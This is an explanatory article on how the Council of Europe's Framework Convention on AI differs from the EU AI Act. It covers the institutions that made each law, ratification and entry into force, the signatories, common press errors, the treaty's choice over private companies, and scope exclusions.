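# The Council of Europe AI Convention and the EU AI Act: how they differ and why they are confused

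## Two European organisations and their two AI laws

The Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence and the European Union's AI Act are separate laws from separate organisations, which completed them four days apart in May 2024. Reports that month attributed both to a third body, the European Council, which adopted neither. Belitz (2024) made this mistake in the headline of a law firm's article, *The European Council adopts the EU AI Act*. A photo caption in Daily Sabah (2024) placed the session that adopted the treaty "at the European Council in Strasbourg".

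The treaty (the Convention) is a framework convention on artificial intelligence, and its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join it promise to keep the use of AI consistent with all three. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is EU legislation that puts duties directly on the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU.

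### The organisations and the three "Councils"

The Council of Europe is the older and larger organisation. It was founded in 1949, has 46 member states, is based in Strasbourg, and works for democracy, human rights and the rule of law, according to its own guide to the confusing names. It works mainly by drafting treaties, which each state can decide whether to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg, has the final say on what that treaty means, and its judgments bind the states concerned. Later treaties deal with personal data (1981) and cybercrime (2001). The AI Convention is number 225 in the organisation's treaty series.

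The European Union has 27 member states, which have given some of their law-making power to common institutions. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU usually adopt it together. The EU has its own court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, whose other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. So the same 27 governments took part in both decisions of May 2024, through their foreign ministers for the Convention and their digital ministers for the AI Act.

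Those digital ministers were meeting as the Council of the European Union, which consists of one national minister from each EU state, with different ministers attending depending on the subject. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024), they approved the AI Act unanimously. Eurostat's *Glossary:Council of the European Union* (2021) lists the other names in use for this institution as the EU Council, the Council of Ministers, or simply the Council. The name "Council of Ministers" is easy to confuse with the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, which adopted the Convention.

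The European Council is another EU institution. Its members are the heads of state or government of the EU countries, its own president and the president of the Commission. They usually meet four times a year to set the EU's direction, but the European Council "does not pass laws", according to the European Union's *European Council* page. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* records that in October 2020 the European Council asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the AI Act the following April.

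The two organisations share a flag, so pictures do not help a reader tell them apart. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the design, a circle of twelve gold stars on blue, in December 1955. According to the Council of Europe's *The European flag*, the European Parliament took up the design in 1983, the European Council approved it in 1985, and the EU's institutions began flying the flag in 1986. A Strasbourg dateline is not much of a clue either, since the European Parliament holds most of its full sessions there.

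### A treaty and a regulation

The more consequential difference is the kind of law each organisation made. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they must then act through their own law. Article 1(2) of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each Party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to its provisions. Most of the substantive articles follow the same pattern. Under Article 15(2), for example, each Party must "seek to ensure" that, as appropriate for the context, people dealing with an AI system are told that it is not a human. A company that hides the fact that its chatbot is an AI does not breach the Convention, because the duty lies with the state. Whether the company has broken any law depends on what its own country has enacted.

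The word "framework" in the title reflects how much room the Parties have in carrying out the Convention. According to the explanatory report that accompanies it (Council of Europe, 2024), "adopt or maintain" allows a Party to rely on existing laws, pass new ones, or use official guidance, court rulings, agreements with industry or some mixture of these. The wording is loose because it had to fit the legal systems of all who took part in the drafting, including the 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and eleven other countries, among them the United States, Japan and Argentina. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Convention makes sense only against this background, as a treaty that states negotiated within the Council of Europe.

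An EU regulation needs no such second step, because it applies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to copy it into statute. An EU *directive* does set goals that each state writes into its own law, and in that one respect it works more like the Convention. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, refer to "uniform obligations for operators" (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). Operators include providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. National governments still have work to do, such as naming the authorities that supervise these companies.

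The AI Act and the Convention are both legally binding. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had produced. The Convention also creates legal obligations, but they fall on states, and on the EU if it joins as a Party.

Their purposes also differ. The AI Act is partly a market law, and its stated aims include a single, harmonised market for AI across the EU. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, and it creates no new human rights. It calls on states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI.

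### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty binds only those that consent to it, so it takes effect in stages, which news reports easily confuse. *Adoption* settles the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, but this did not give any state duties under it. *Signature* is a state's formal sign that it supports the treaty and may join. Article 30 makes the Convention "subject to ratification, acceptance or approval", so a signature alone does not bind the signatory to the treaty's duties. *Ratification* is the later act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Acceptance and approval have the same effect. The EU signed on 5 September 2024 but did not ratify until 15 May 2026, at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

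*Entry into force* is when the duties begin. The Convention first needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed. If these conditions were met on 10 March, it would enter into force on 1 July. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed only the EU's ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), and the Convention was not yet in force.

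EU states neither sign nor ratify a regulation. Once the Parliament and the Council of the EU have both approved it, their presidents sign the final text. They signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, the date in its official title. The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force, becoming law, twenty days later on 1 August. A regulation can be in force before companies have to comply with most of it, and most of the AI Act's rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The two dates are easy to confuse because the Council of the EU uses nearly the same phrase for both, saying that the Act "enters into force" in 2024 and that most of its rules "come into force" in 2026.

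The events of 2024 ran in this order:

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention in Strasbourg | Settles the text; binds no state yet |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council of the EU gives the AI Act final approval in Brussels | Completes the votes needed to pass the law |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Makes it law in all EU states; most duties start later |
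| 5 September 2024 | The Convention opens for signature in Vilnius | Lets states and the EU sign; ratification must follow |

The two timelines overlap, which is probably one reason people confuse the two texts. The AI Act became law between the Convention's adoption and its first signatures. Other dates for the Act also circulate, because the Parliament had voted for it in March. ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024), published on 20 May, described the treaty as coming "just a few months after" the EU's approval of the AI Act. That fits the Parliament's vote, but the ministers did not give their final approval until the next day. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the Convention in Vilnius, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, welcomed the event with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", although the AI Act was not the text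 being signed.

### Why the two texts look alike

The Convention and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same way. Article 2 of the Convention and Article 3(1) of the AI Act both describe a machine-based system that, for stated or unstated goals, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Both list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. These outputs "may influence" physical or virtual environments in the Convention's definition and "can influence" them in the AI Act's.

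The only substantive difference between the two definitions is how they treat autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the AI Act's definitions, defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Some autonomy is therefore required, while adaptiveness is optional. *Recital 12* of the AI Act explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity to learn and change while in use. The Convention mentions both only in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary. Few systems seem likely to meet one definition but not the other.

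The likeness is deliberate. The Convention's drafters took their wording from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, revised in November 2023. They did this partly to make terms more consistent across AI laws, according to the explanatory report. The EU's legislators also aligned their definition with the work of international organisations.

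But a shared definition settles only what counts as AI, not who owes a duty or to whom. Its meaning under the two laws could also diverge over time. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The court's rulings would not bind Norway or Japan, for example, in interpreting the Convention if either ratified it. Parties may also specify the Convention's definition further in their own law, as long as they do not narrow it.

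The phrase "risk-based", which both organisations use in their publicity, is an even weaker similarity. The EU's legislators sorted uses of AI by risk in the AI Act, whereas the Convention leaves each Party to match its measures to the severity and probability of harm.

Each organisation also claimed a world first. In its statement on the adoption, the Council of Europe called the Convention the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In August, the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) called the AI Act the "world's first comprehensive regulation on artificial intelligence". The Law Society of Ireland's news item *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024) included versions of both claims, and a reader could understandably assume that one of them had to be wrong.

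Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of law, and their qualifying words matter. Governments had already agreed on AI principles through the OECD in 2019 and UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, in 2021, but those texts were recommendations, not treaties. Binding AI rules also existed before the AI Act. For example, China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, but they covered only one type of AI.

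Without the qualifiers, these claims are wrong. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) at one point describes the Convention as the first international agreement on AI governance, which overlooks the earlier OECD and UNESCO texts. EU ministers made a similar mistake in the headline of their press release, Council of the European Union's *AI Act* (2024), which called the Act "the first worldwide rules on AI". The Act's rules are EU law, not worldwide rules, and the description better fits the treaty adopted four days earlier.

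## Who signed the treaty, who is bound, and what was misreported

Twenty states and the EU have signed the Convention, but only the EU has ratified it, so the treaty does not yet bind anyone. The signatories include the United Kingdom and the United States but no EU member state. Law firms, trade publications and news sites have got one or more of these facts wrong, or attributed the AI Act to the wrong organisation. The errors below are individual examples, and it is not known how common such mistakes are.

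### Who adopted the AI Act

Clym's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act officially passed* (2024) opens by saying that the Council of Europe adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024. The Council of the EU approved the Act on that date, not the Council of Europe. This mix-up matters more than most because a reader could conclude that 46 governments, including those of the United Kingdom and Turkey, which are outside the EU, had approved the Act, and perhaps that it applied in their countries.

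Two law firms instead wrote that the European Council had approved the AI Act. Belitz, of Bird & Bird, did so in both the headline and first sentence of an article, and Faegre Drinker's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) did the same a day later. This error doesn't mislead readers about where the Act applies, because the European Council is an EU body. But the European Council consists of presidents and prime ministers, and the vote was taken by their digital ministers.

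Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, tried to clear up the confusion in its newsletter that month. It correctly explained that the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, that the European Council belongs to the EU, and that the convention and the AI Act are different texts. But it then wrote that the European Council had given the AI Act its final approval, when that approval came from the Council of the EU, a third body with a similar name.

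The same error appears in government documents. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, a British technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the "European Council" had published a proposal to apply the AI Act to a limited extent in Northern Ireland (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission made the proposal, according to Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*. The usual title of such documents may explain the error. The Commission writes a "proposal for a Council decision", which the Council of the EU then adopts.

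### The 21 signatories

When the Convention opened for signature in September 2024, the EU signed for itself, as a separate legal body. None of its 27 member states signed then or has signed since. At the time, *‘We must not let AI shape us’*, Sbeglia Nin's article for the trade publication RCR Wireless, wrongly listed "European Union (EU) member states" among the signatories. Global Government Forum's *First global AI treaty signed by US, UK and EU governments* (2024) contained the same error.

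The full list, from the Dutch government's treaty register as it stood in October 2026, is short:

| Signatories | Signed on 5 September 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states (15) | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Montenegro (November 2024), Liechtenstein (February 2025), Switzerland (March 2025), Ukraine (May 2025), Bosnia and Herzegovina (December 2025), Armenia (January 2026), North Macedonia (May 2026), Albania (June 2026) |
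| Other states (5) | Israel, United States | Canada and Japan (February 2025), Uruguay (September 2025) |
| European Union | European Union | |

The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total of 21 signatories when Albania signed. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. So the treaty has wide support among the organisation's non-EU members, and all 27 EU states are absent for a legal reason.

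### Why no EU member state has signed

The member states have given the EU sole power over some matters and kept or shared power over others. If a treaty falls partly within national powers, the EU and its member states often both join, in what lawyers call a "mixed" agreement. If the EU has exclusive power, it joins alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked EU ministers to approve ratification, puts the Convention in the "EU only" category.

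The argument rests on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Under that article, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The EU's Court of Justice has held that an agreement can have this effect when EU law already covers most of the agreement's subject.

According to the Commission, the AI Act covers most of the Convention's subject. Both texts cover public bodies and, in principle, private companies, and both exclude national security, military uses and much research. The Act also sets out many of the Convention's duties in more detail, including those on risk assessment, record-keeping and transparency. Because the Act sets common rules for all 27 EU countries, separate national commitments in the same field could interfere with those rules. The Commission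 concluded that "only the Union should become a party".

France and Germany will still have to respect the Convention once it is in force, because Article 216(2) of the same EU treaty makes agreements concluded by the EU binding on its member states. This obligation comes from EU law and does not make them Parties or add to the number of ratifications. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, a news item on the EU's ratification in May 2026, wrongly described the EU, "alongside individual member states", as now formally party to the treaty. No member state had joined, and even the EU will not be a Party in the full sense until the Convention enters into force.

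EU member states could still join the Convention later, depending on how many votes the EU gets in the Conference of the Parties, which will review how the Parties are carrying out the Convention. The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If the other Parties do not agree, the Commission plans to propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the EU. The Parties have twelve months from the Convention's entry into force to settle the Conference's rules by consensus, so a decision is probably some way off.

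### Where "more than 50 countries" comes from

AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* (2026) describes the Convention as "signed by 50+ countries". In fact, 20 countries and the EU have signed it. The larger figure most likely comes from a count of the 57 countries that negotiated the text, which were the 46 Council of Europe members and eleven other states.

Early reports mostly used the figure correctly. On the day of the first signatures, Proto Thema (2024), a Greek newspaper, cited a Financial Times report that over 50 countries had worked on the treaty. Capital Brief's *US, UK, EU sign first global AI treaty* reported that 57 countries developed the text and ten participants signed it. But the summary at the top of Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024) already described the Convention as "adopted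 by 57 countries". The Committee of Ministers adopted it, and only the 46 member states sit on that committee. AlgeriaTech's article counts the negotiating countries as signatories, referring to the 27 EU states "plus the 50+ other signatories". That would total more than 77 countries, though only 57 negotiated the treaty.

*Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* (De La Feld, 2024) lists the eleven non-member states that took part in negotiating the treaty. Five of them have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. GZERO Media wrongly listed the Vatican among the first signatories, probably because the Holy See had taken part in the negotiations.

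Even the Commission's proposal wrongly lists Montenegro among those that signed on 5 September 2024. The Dutch register gives 5 November, and De La Feld's list of the first ten signatories does not include Montenegro.

### One ratification so far

The most misleading error concerns whether the treaty is in force. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, accurately reported the first signatures for BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. But according to an update dated August 2025, which now appears above the story, the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty, it had "crossed the ratification threshold", and it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

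None of this happened. The United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified, and France had not even signed. The Dutch register lists no ratification before 15 May 2026, when the EU became the first to ratify. The British part of the claim was easy to check at the time. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Lord Alton of Liverpool asked ministers in the House of Lords in July 2025, a month before the update, when the United Kingdom would ratify. The date in the update may have made the claim more believable because it fits the treaty's timetable, under which a fifth ratification in July 2025 would have led to entry into force on 1 November.

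Reports also confused the stages of the EU's ratification. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU on 5 September 2024. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU "conclude" the Convention, the EU's term for giving a treaty its final approval. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to Parliament's record of the vote. Parliament's consent was necessary, but the Council of the EU decides whether to conclude a treaty. The EU then ratified the Convention on 15 May.

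The Council of Europe accurately described the European Parliament's March vote as a step in the EU's "internal procedure". European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented it as consent to the EU's signature, but Jourová had signed for the EU 18 months earlier. AlgeriaTech called it a vote "to ratify", but the EU did not ratify until two months later.

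Other writers treated signature itself as binding. Digital Watch said the Convention would be legally binding for "signatory states", and Sbeglia Nin wrote that it would take effect three months after it had five signatories. By that rule it would have been in force by the start of 2025, because ten participants signed on the first day, seven of them Council of Europe members. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending, but does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.

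### What entry into force still requires

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the Convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. The Convention therefore needs four more ratifications, three from member states and one from any signatory.

If Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Japan all ratified, there would be five ratifications including the EU's, three of them from Council of Europe members, and both conditions would be met. If Canada, Japan, the United States and Uruguay ratified instead, the total would again be five, but none would be from a member state, so the Convention would stay out of force until three member states also ratified. Because of the waiting period, even if the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

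Until the Convention is in force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it may sign, so Capital Brief was wrong to describe it as open for signing by any nation. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite other countries to join. AlgeriaTech lists China, India, Russia and Brazil as major powers that "have not signed", but none of them was entitled to, so their absence is not evidence that they rejected the treaty.

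The Dutch register lists only the EU's ratification, but it can be out of date. Its change log shows that earlier signatures and the EU's ratification were added 4 to 31 days after they took place. The copy from late October 2026 could therefore be missing a ratification from the preceding month, and it cannot show anything later. Four more ratifications in so short a time would be much faster than before, since the treaty gained only one in its first two years.

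### The United Kingdom and the United States

The British government has signed the Convention but has not given a date for ratifying it. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when it would ratify. The minister, Lord Leong, replied with a general statement about international cooperation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

On 23 June, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Clement-Jones asked again and quoted the government's earlier statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the treaty was ratified. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, again gave no date. She said the Convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion, including to regulate AI sector by sector. Her answer suggests that ministers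 think the United Kingdom could comply without a general AI law, but it does not commit them to ratifying.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, by contrast, concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that an AI bill was needed to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group added that the government had missed the deadline for its reply and made no commitments.

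The United States signed under President Biden. A senior official in his administration told the Financial Times that it saw "significant added value" in the Council of Europe's work on AI, according to Proto Thema. In a House of Lords debate in March 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a speaker listing the signatories noted that the American signature dated from "the previous Administration". The Dutch register lists no further American step towards ratification or away from the treaty. It is unclear whether the Trump administration intends to ratify. Ratification in the usual form would require the consent of two thirds of the senators voting.

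Signing the Convention did not place the United Kingdom or the United States under the AI Act, and ratifying it would not either, because the Act is EU law and neither country is in the EU. British and American companies can still have duties under the Act when they do business in the EU, whether or not their governments signed the treaty.

The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, with a partial exception for Northern Ireland that is unrelated to the Convention. Some EU law still applies there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom. The proposal that Narayan described would add the AI Act to that law to a limited extent, but only if both sides agree in a joint committee. In May 2026, officials had finished exchanging views on the Act and were due to report to that committee, according to the *Joint statement following the meeting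 of the Specialised Committee* (2026).

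## Which organisations each law covers, and the choice over private companies

The AI Act covers both public and private organisations, including many based outside the EU. Each Party to the Convention must apply it to its own public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have announced their choices so far, and each took a different approach.

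### Public authorities and their contractors

Article 3 of the Convention covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from planning and design to the system's retirement. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the Convention, with no opt-out, to these activities when public authorities or private actors working on their behalf carry them out.

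According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, "public authority" in the treaty includes public bodies at every level, from town councils to supranational organisations, so the EU's own institutions would count. It also includes private persons while they exercise official powers. The report says the treaty also covers firms that work under a public contract or provide public services. If a city hires a company to run software that picks out benefit claims for investigation, the state has to apply the treaty as if the city ran the software itself. Some cases will be harder to classify, because the treaty does not define what it means to act on an authority's behalf.

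### The choice over other companies

All other private AI, such as a bank's credit-scoring system, comes under Article 3(1)(b). Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from it. The Party can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main principles and obligations, to private companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a private-actor declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time.

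The phrase "other appropriate measures" is loose but sets some limits. The explanatory report rules out merely acknowledging the risks, and Article 3 forbids a Party to use this option to cut back its existing human rights obligations. But the report accepts existing laws and voluntary measures, as it does for the rest of the treaty. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that neither the treaty nor the report clarifies what the measures can be. This is slightly overstated, since the report gives examples. However, neither text sets a minimum, so it would be hard to show that a Party had done too little.

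Article 3(1)(a) of the treaty covers private companies that design, develop or deploy AI on behalf of public authorities, and Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to address the risks of all other private AI too. Readers who overlook the second provision can think that the treaty leaves ordinary companies out. Marcu omitted it in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a summary for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and wrote that the treaty applies to private companies only if they do such work for public authorities.

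Even a Party that applies the treaty's obligations to private companies has to do so through its own law, so it is also a mistake to think that the treaty regulates companies directly.

### The three declarations so far

In October 2026, the Dutch treaty register listed declarations on private companies from Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs, so the lack of a British or American declaration does not show what either government will choose.

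Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to "activities of private actors", but it did not name a law it would use to do this. Ukraine, also on signing, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them. The EU declared when it ratified that it, too, would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, and it named the AI Act as the law it will use.

### How the EU's declaration links the two laws

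In its declaration, the EU commits to applying the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will do so by implementing the AI Act. EU ministers approved this wording on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Article 3 of the decision requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The decision's examples of other relevant law include the EU's rules on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and defective products.

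The AI Act is therefore the EU's main means of meeting its obligations under the Convention, but the two remain separate laws. A Spanish bank gains no new duties from the declaration and must still comply with the AI Act. If EU legislators weakened the Act below the Convention's standards, a company that followed the weaker rules would still comply with the Act, but the EU could be in breach of its obligations to the other Parties. If the Parties amended the Convention, the AI Act would stay the same until EU legislators changed it.

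The Convention's principles also extend to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, while the AI Act reserves most of its detailed duties for high-risk systems. The EU will probably need its other laws to cover the rest, and the declaration says they "may also apply". The declaration does not mention AI that a European company develops purely for export. The AI Act generally does not cover such systems unless someone uses their output in the EU, and it is unclear how the EU would address their risks under Article 3(1)(b) of the Convention.

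Article 27 of the Convention deals with a different overlap, between the treaty and EU law in relations among EU members. If France and Germany were both Parties, they would apply EU rules in their dealings with each other on matters the Convention also covers. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause. It has little effect for now because no EU member state is joining the treaty, but it would matter if member states later joined alongside the EU.

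According to the explanatory report, the Convention still applies in full between the EU and other Parties under this clause. If Japan ratifies, for example, the EU could not answer a Japanese complaint simply by showing that it had followed its own law. The clause also extends to non-EU Parties bound by EU rules because they take part in the EU's internal market, which could include Norway.

### Switzerland's decision to ratify without copying the AI Act

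A country outside the EU can join the Convention without adopting anything like the AI Act. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, chose this course on 12 February 2025, when it decided to ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law where necessary, preferably sector by sector. Rules covering all sectors would be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government also planned non-binding measures, including industry agreements, and asked for a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026.

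Switzerland has since signed the Convention but not ratified it. It had made no declaration on private actors by October 2026, so its formal choice about private companies was still open. Whatever it chooses, Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act for those sales.

### Why the treaty leaves a choice

The choice over private companies was a late compromise. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the negotiations for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described how it came about in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, gave an advisory opinion on the draft. In December 2023 the negotiators still had one option that covered private companies fully and two weaker ones. Before the final meeting in March 2024, they added versions that would let states opt out. The drafting group, which was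 closed to observers, then produced the present system with no time for meaningful debate in the full committee.

Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. These reports are hard to check because the drafting sessions were confidential.

In *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the different treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole", since private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. It also argued that the choice conflicts with states' existing duty to protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected on similar grounds and criticised the option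 of relying on non-binding rules. Civil society groups had warned the negotiators that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". That warning applies less to the final text, which requires every Party to at least address the risks.

The case for flexibility is that a stricter treaty might have had fewer members. The Assembly accepted that the drafters had to accommodate "diverse legal and political traditions", and it valued the prospect of a treaty with members around the world. If the United States or Japan had rejected the Convention, it would not have required them to address the risks of their companies' AI. The explanatory report also says that Parties choosing "other appropriate measures" are expected to develop their approach over time.

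Critics replied that states with objections could have had their own exception. In a letter to the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, they argued that the United States should seek one rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because the treaty would then have covered private companies by default. Under the final text, any Party can choose full coverage, as Norway did, but one that prefers looser measures does not have to meet special conditions.

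It is too early to tell whether the compromise worked. All four countries that reportedly wanted a narrower treaty have signed it, which is some evidence in favour of flexibility, but none has ratified it or made a declaration. The Assembly urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty's obligations fully to private companies, and the Forum on Information and Democracy made a similar appeal to signatories in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024). Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, has already chosen not to do so. The Assembly hoped that regular reporting and peer pressure would raise standards, but neither can fully begin until the Convention is in force.

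### Whom the AI Act reaches

The AI Act applies to public and private organisations alike under Article 2, and it does not give governments a similar choice over private companies. For example, a city hospital and a private clinic that use the same diagnostic system are both deployers. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers located in the EU. It also covers importers and distributors.

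The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. If a Canadian company ranks job applicants on its own servers in Canada for an employer in Paris, the Act applies because the employer uses the rankings in France. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that output reaching the EU by accident may not be enough.

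The Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under law-enforcement or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU or its member states, if those authorities provide adequate safeguards for people's rights.

Countries around the world can join the Convention, so the European Commission described it as having "a broader geographic reach" than the AI Act. That is true of its possible membership, but the AI Act can already apply to a company in India, which has not joined the Convention, if the company sells an AI system in the EU.

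### National security, defence and research

The two laws' exclusions for security, defence and research are similar but not identical:

| Area | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A Party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but they must respect international law | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them |
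| Defence | Excludes all "matters relating to national defence" | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes |
| Research | Excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excludes systems made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions |

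A system with both security and civilian uses remains partly covered by both laws. If an intelligence agency and a city's traffic police use the same facial recognition software, both laws can still apply to the police's use. According to the explanatory report, the Convention covers ordinary law enforcement as long as national security interests are not at stake.

The Convention's security exemption is optional, since a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security activities. The EU ministers' decision describes these activities as simply "excluded from the scope of the Convention". Babická and Giacomin misquote the exemption as covering "national interests", without the word "security". That wording could extend the exemption to trade or industrial policy, which the actual text does not allow.

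The Parliamentary Assembly proposed narrowing these exclusions by letting Parties restrict the treaty only where necessary for national security or defence, and by removing the separate defence exclusion. The Committee of Ministers kept both exclusions. The drafters had taken the wording on defence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. Babická and Giacomin reply that the organisation's human rights law still applies to defence, and the explanatory report also accepts that international law continues to cover it. The exclusions therefore do not reduce a state's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights.

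### One CV-screening tool, three buyers

Suppose a software firm in India sells the same CV-screening tool to a private employer in Germany, a private employer in Norway and a public authority in England. Suppose also that the Convention is in force and Norway and the United Kingdom have ratified it.

The AI Act covers the German sale, with the Indian firm as the provider and the employer as the deployer. It lists tools that filter job applications among its high-risk uses. In May 2026 EU legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the detailed duties for employment systems until 2 December 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Germany is not a Party to the Convention, but the EU is, and it meets its treaty obligations for this sale mainly through the AI Act. Neither the firm nor the employer has separate treaty duties.

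The Norwegian sale is more complicated because Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to it. An EU regulation applies there only after the EEA countries and the EU add it to the EEA Agreement and Norway brings it into national law. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set out a plan for a Norwegian AI law to take effect in late summer 2026. According to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, Norway missed that target and the government now hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027.

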